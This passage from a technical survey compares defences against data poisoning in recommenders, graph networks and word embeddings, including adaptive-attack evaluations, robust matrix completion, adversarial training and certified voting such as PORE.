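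### Seven graph defences under adaptive attack

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published graph defences and found that hardly any had been tested against one. Most researchers had attacked an undefended network and tested whether the same changes also harmed the defended one, which can show only that the defence stops attacks designed for a different network.

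The team chose seven defences, usually the most cited of each type, before running any experiments. They measured robustness over a range of attack budgets, so that a defence couldn't look good because of one favourable budget. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only accuracy above that of a model that ignores the links, since a defender could always discard a badly poisoned graph.

The adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. In attacks on the whole graph, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network, and most of the others made little difference. Two kept some of their advantage. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the node features, did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora. The other replaces the average over a node's neighbours with a form of median, which a few planted neighbours can't shift as far.

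Some defences took little work to break. A first working attack on the filter that deletes links between dissimilar nodes took about half an hour, and one on low-rank reconstruction took three days. Mujkanovic's team also published their altered graphs as a quick test for new defences, but they warn that passing it is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, low-rank reconstruction would partly pass if the test left out the graphs made specifically to attack it.

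*GPromptShield* (2026) attributes these failures to defences that rely on a single property of planted links, such as dissimilar neighbours or small singular values. An attacker can evade such a defence by constraining the attack to avoid that property. The paper describes training a detector on attack-generated links instead, treating them as coming from a different distribution than honest links. Because this detector learns from particular attacks, it also needs to be tested against adaptive ones.

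### Embeddings that are already low-rank

Low-rank reconstruction adds little to matrix factorisation or word embeddings, because both already compress their tables in a similar way. The earlier attacks still moved recommender and DeepWalk vectors with 64 entries and GloVe vectors with 100 or 300, which suggests that compression alone is not enough protection. This is an inference, because those experiments attacked ordinary embeddings without a separate reconstruction step. *Low-rank Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Recommender Systems* studies this defence for recommenders.

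The t-PINE results support the inference for graphs. t-PINE's vectors barely moved when Nettack attacked the Citeseer and Cora graphs, but on PolBlogs the share of targets it classified correctly fell from 87% to 30%. Entezari's team suggest that the drop occurred because the target blogs had more links, which allowed Nettack to make more changes.

Shorter t-PINE vectors were harder to attack, so a defender could use fewer entries than usual. But ten entries are far too few to distinguish the meanings of 400,000 words. Shorter vectors also gave no clear protection in GloVe, where the attack raised the similarity of the two targeted words slightly more with 100 entries than with 300.

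Low-rank compression removes changes that don't fit the matrix's main patterns, but many attacks add data that does fit them. A fake user who copies a real profile adds a row identical to an existing one, so the matrix's rank doesn't increase. Schuster's attack on shared contexts similarly makes the source word's row more like the target's, so a reconstruction that preserves the target's row will tend to preserve the imitation too.

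### Separating honest columns from corrupted ones

Robust matrix completion tries to recover the honest table and identify the corrupted part in the same calculation. *Matrix completion with column manipulation* (2011) considers a table in which some columns are entirely corrupt and may contain any values. For a recommender, each column would be a user. The method first trims columns with too many observations, then splits the table into a low-rank part L and a corrupted part C. In its usual form, the calculation is

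minimise (sum of L's singular values) + λ · (sum of the lengths of C's columns)

where L + C must match every observed cell

The first term favours tables with few patterns. The second adds a penalty for each column treated as corrupt, so C should be zero for honest users. If a fake user's ratings fit none of the common patterns, putting them in C makes the sum of the two terms smaller.

The paper proves that this works under certain conditions. The honest part must have a low rank r, and no few rows or columns may dominate its patterns. The observed cells in the honest columns must be at random positions and make up a large enough share p of the cells. For a table with n rows and n columns, the share γ of corrupted columns must also be no larger than about

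p / ( r^1.5 · (log n)³ )

The limit depends on p because fake users can rate every item, while honest users rate only a small share. The proof requires γ/p, the ratio of fake to honest ratings for an average item, to be far below one, but a 1% attack on MovieLens raises it to almost two.

If the unstated constant in the formula is 1, then with 138,000 users and only one pattern of taste, the guarantee allows roughly 0.0003% of the columns to be corrupt, which is less than half a user. The constant would have to be about 3,000 for the guarantee to cover 1% of columns, and larger still for a realistic number of patterns. The method might work better in practice than its guarantee suggests, but the paper's experiments use synthetic data.

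Real ratings also violate the assumption of random positions, because people rate films they chose to watch and rate popular films far more often. *Robust Matrix Completion* (2014) notes that all earlier work on tables without noise assumed uniform sampling. Its own results allow for noise but do not provide exact recovery of the table.

Graphs and text have no missing cells in this sense, because a 0 is also an observation, so p = 1. Even then, with ten patterns and a constant of 1, the formula allows less than one corrupt column among Cora's 2,810, while removing 250 links can alter up to 500. Another version of the method looks for scattered corrupt cells instead of whole columns, which suits edge flips better. But unusual honest links are scattered too, so in the club example this version could treat the ten links between partners as the corruption.

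For text, the result depends on whether the attacked word already exists. If the attacker made it up, its whole column comes from planted text, so there is no genuine column to recover. The defender could only drop the word, but genuine new words may have equally unusual columns. If the word already exists, its column mixes genuine and planted counts, so discarding the column would lose the genuine counts too.

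### Training against shifted vectors

In adversarial training, a recommender learns to give good recommendations even after someone has shifted its vectors slightly. The standard method minimises

Loss(θ) + λ · Loss(θ + Δ)

where θ is the set of user and item vectors, and Δ is the shift of length at most ε that raises the loss most. At each step, the program calculates the direction in which the loss rises fastest, shifts the vectors a distance ε that way, and updates the model to do well with both the original and the shifted vectors.

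Suppose a user with the vector (1, 0) prefers an item at (0.8, 0) to one at (0.7, 0.6). The model scores them 0.8 and 0.7, in the right order. Shifting the user's vector by 0.2 in the worst direction changes the scores to 0.77 and 0.80 and reverses the order. Adversarial training therefore moves the vectors until the preferred item stays ahead by a safer margin.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, argue against using the same ε for every user, because an attack usually reaches only a minority of them. A large ε worsens recommendations for users who were never at risk, while a small one leaves vulnerable users exposed.

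Zhang's team attacked matrix factorisation and LightGCN on the Gowalla data to find out which users are vulnerable, and checked the recommendations ten times during training. Most users never had a target item in their top 50, and almost none had one at every check. For LightGCN, the team report that users whose data the model fitted well were more likely to be affected. When the model learns a user's tastes closely, it also learns the false connections that fake users created between those tastes and the target.

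Vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT) estimates how well the model fits each user as training proceeds, and applies the largest perturbations to the best-fitted users. Across several recommenders and attacks, VAT reduced the average success of attacks by 21.53% and improved recommendation quality by 12.36% over the undefended models. If the first figure is a relative reduction, almost four fifths of the attacks' success remained, and an attacker might be able to offset the reduction by using more accounts.

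*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) partly explains why this defence also improves quality. It proves that, after the same initial training, one round of adversarial training gives a lower recommendation error than one round of ordinary training, and it extends the analysis to poisoned data. The proof uses a simplified model in which the data follow bell curves, and it limits the size of the shifts.

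Adversarial training protects against small shifts in the vectors, but a poisoner who changes the data can move a rarely rated item's vector a long way. The training loss also includes the fake users' ratings, so the model learns to preserve their preferences. An adaptive attacker could include VAT in the surrogate model and choose fake profiles that still work after this training.

### Recommenders that vote

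A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the result by more than a stated amount, so its guarantee also covers adaptive attacks. PORE, by Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, provides such a proof for recommenders. It works with any recommendation method:

1. Draw a random sample of s users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Have that recommender suggest one item to each user in the sample.
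3. Repeat this many times with new samples.
4. Recommend to each user the N items with the most votes.

If there are few fake users, many samples contain none of them, so the attacker can't influence the votes from those samples. PORE guarantees that at least r of the N items it would recommend to a user without an attack stay on the list.

The size of the guarantee depends on how many extra votes the attacker can obtain. Let B be the number of possible samples that contain the user and at least one fake account, divided by the number that contain the user and only honest accounts. To leave fewer than r of the original items on a list of ten, the attacker has to lift 11 − r new items above the original item in r-th place. The attacker can't do this if

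share of r-th item > ( B + combined share of the new items ) / (11 − r)

where the shares are those of the honest votes.

Jia and colleagues tested PORE on MovieLens-100k, which has 943 users, using samples of 200 users. In an invented example, one user's top ten items have 20%, 15%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% and 3% of the votes, and ten other items have 1% each. If the defender knew these shares exactly, the formula would give the following guarantees.

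| Fake users | Samples without any fake user | B | Items guaranteed to stay, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0.27 | 6 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.61 | 4 |
| 3 | 49% | 1.03 | 2 |
| 4 | 39% | 1.58 | 1 |
| 5 | 30% | 2.26 | 0 |

A user with more concentrated votes would have a stronger guarantee. But with these settings, PORE can't guarantee even one item against more than ten fake users (1.1% of the number of real users), even if every recommender votes for the same item. Smaller samples would extend the guarantee to more fake users but make each recommender less accurate.

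These are worst-case limits, and a real attack would probably do less damage. The proof allows each fake user to rate all 1,682 films, although a profile like that would be easy to detect. Jia and colleagues suggest limiting the number of ratings per fake user to get stronger guarantees.

PORE also offers little protection against promotion, the goal of most attacks on recommenders. Guaranteeing six of ten items leaves four places open, and a seller needs only one. With these settings, PORE cannot guarantee all ten items, even against one fake user, because the tenth item would need more than 27% of the votes and can get at most 10%. Jia and colleagues designed PORE to defend against attacks that reduce the overall quality of recommendations, and left guarantees against promotion to future work.

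Voting does little harm to recommendations when there is no attack. On MovieLens-100k, with samples of 300 users, users had rated 33.3% of the films recommended by voting, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender of the same type. On MovieLens-1M, voting lowered the share from 27.0% to 26.3% for one type of recommender and raised it from 32.4% to 36.3% for another.

PORE's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Jia's team trained 100,000 recommenders by default. With samples of 200 users, PORE therefore processed an average user's ratings about 21,000 times as often as one ordinary recommender making a single pass over the data. Fewer recommenders are enough for good recommendations, but the guarantee is weaker because the estimates of the vote shares are less precise. To calculate the guarantee, the site also needs ratings that it knows are clean.

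### Certificates for graphs

Certifying node classification is easier, because each node has only one correct label. In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the graph, deletes or adds links at random in each, runs a classifier on every copy, and gives each node the most common label. The certified accuracy is the share of nodes whose label is correct and provably can't change under any attack within the budget. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) cites a classifier with a certified accuracy of 60% against an attacker who deletes any ten links.

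Lai's team wanted a guarantee against injected nodes, which resemble fake accounts on a recommender. Deleting links at random works poorly against them because an injected node loses its influence only in copies of the graph where all its links are deleted. If ten injected nodes have five links each and every link has a 90% chance of deletion, all 50 links are deleted in only 0.5% of copies. Their method also deletes whole nodes at random. If each node also has a 90% chance of deletion, the injected nodes lose all their links in at least 66% of copies.

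One version of the method had a certified accuracy of 35% against ten injected nodes with at most five links each, and a version that leaves isolated nodes out of the prediction had 55%. Two older methods that the team adapted to the task certified nothing. The protection is stronger than PORE's only because the task is different. The graph attacker has to overturn a majority vote and can add only 50 links, while PORE's attacker can rate every item and needs only to displace a few items from a list.

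Lai and colleagues also applied their method to recommendations and reported stronger guarantees than a certificate designed for recommenders. Their method doesn't depend on the type of model, so in principle it could certify the labels from a classifier trained on DeepWalk vectors, though not the vectors themselves.

### Why word vectors can't simply vote

Voting requires outputs that can be compared across models, such as a film or a label. Word embeddings trained on different samples of text do not share a coordinate system, because rotating all the vectors in one embedding leaves its dot products unchanged. Averaging two embeddings' vectors for "violin" would therefore be meaningless unless the defender aligned the embeddings first.

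A defender could instead take a vote across the embeddings on the nearest neighbours of "violin", since neighbours are words and can be compared. But most samples would have to be free of poison, and attacks on text plant many sequences. If an attacker plants one sequence in each of 1,250 articles, a random sample of articles must contain at most 0.055% of the corpus to have an even chance of avoiding them all. For a billion-word Wikipedia, that is about 550,000 words, too little text to learn good vectors for most of the vocabulary.

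Voting fails completely for a made-up word. The samples without poison don't contain the word, so every embedding that has a vector for it learned that vector from planted text. PORE avoids this problem because it protects real users, who have honest ratings of their own.

It may be more practical to vote on the final result, such as whether a name in a tweet is a company or a place. Each program in the vote would still need an embedding trained on a small sample, so accuracy might fall more than it did for films.

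### Which defences transfer

The table compares these defences and the filters across the three kinds of data. "Untested" means that the papers discussed here report no test, though other researchers may have run one.

| Defence | Ratings | Graphs | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Held against several known attacks, but failed to detect copied profiles from the vectors | Failed under adaptive attack (similarity of linked nodes) | Held against most ordinary sequences, failed against sequences built from real phrases |
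| Low-rank learning | Ordinary factorisation failed | Reconstruction held in part against Nettack, failed under adaptive attack; DeepWalk's short vectors failed | GloVe's short vectors failed; separate reconstruction untested |
| Robust matrix completion | Untested; the proof's conditions don't fit MovieLens | Untested | Untested |
| Adversarial training | Held in part; adaptive attack untested | Left out of the adaptive tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues | Untested |
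| Certified voting | Held by proof against small attacks on overall quality; no guarantee against promotion | Held by proof for some node labels | Untested; needs a different output to vote on |
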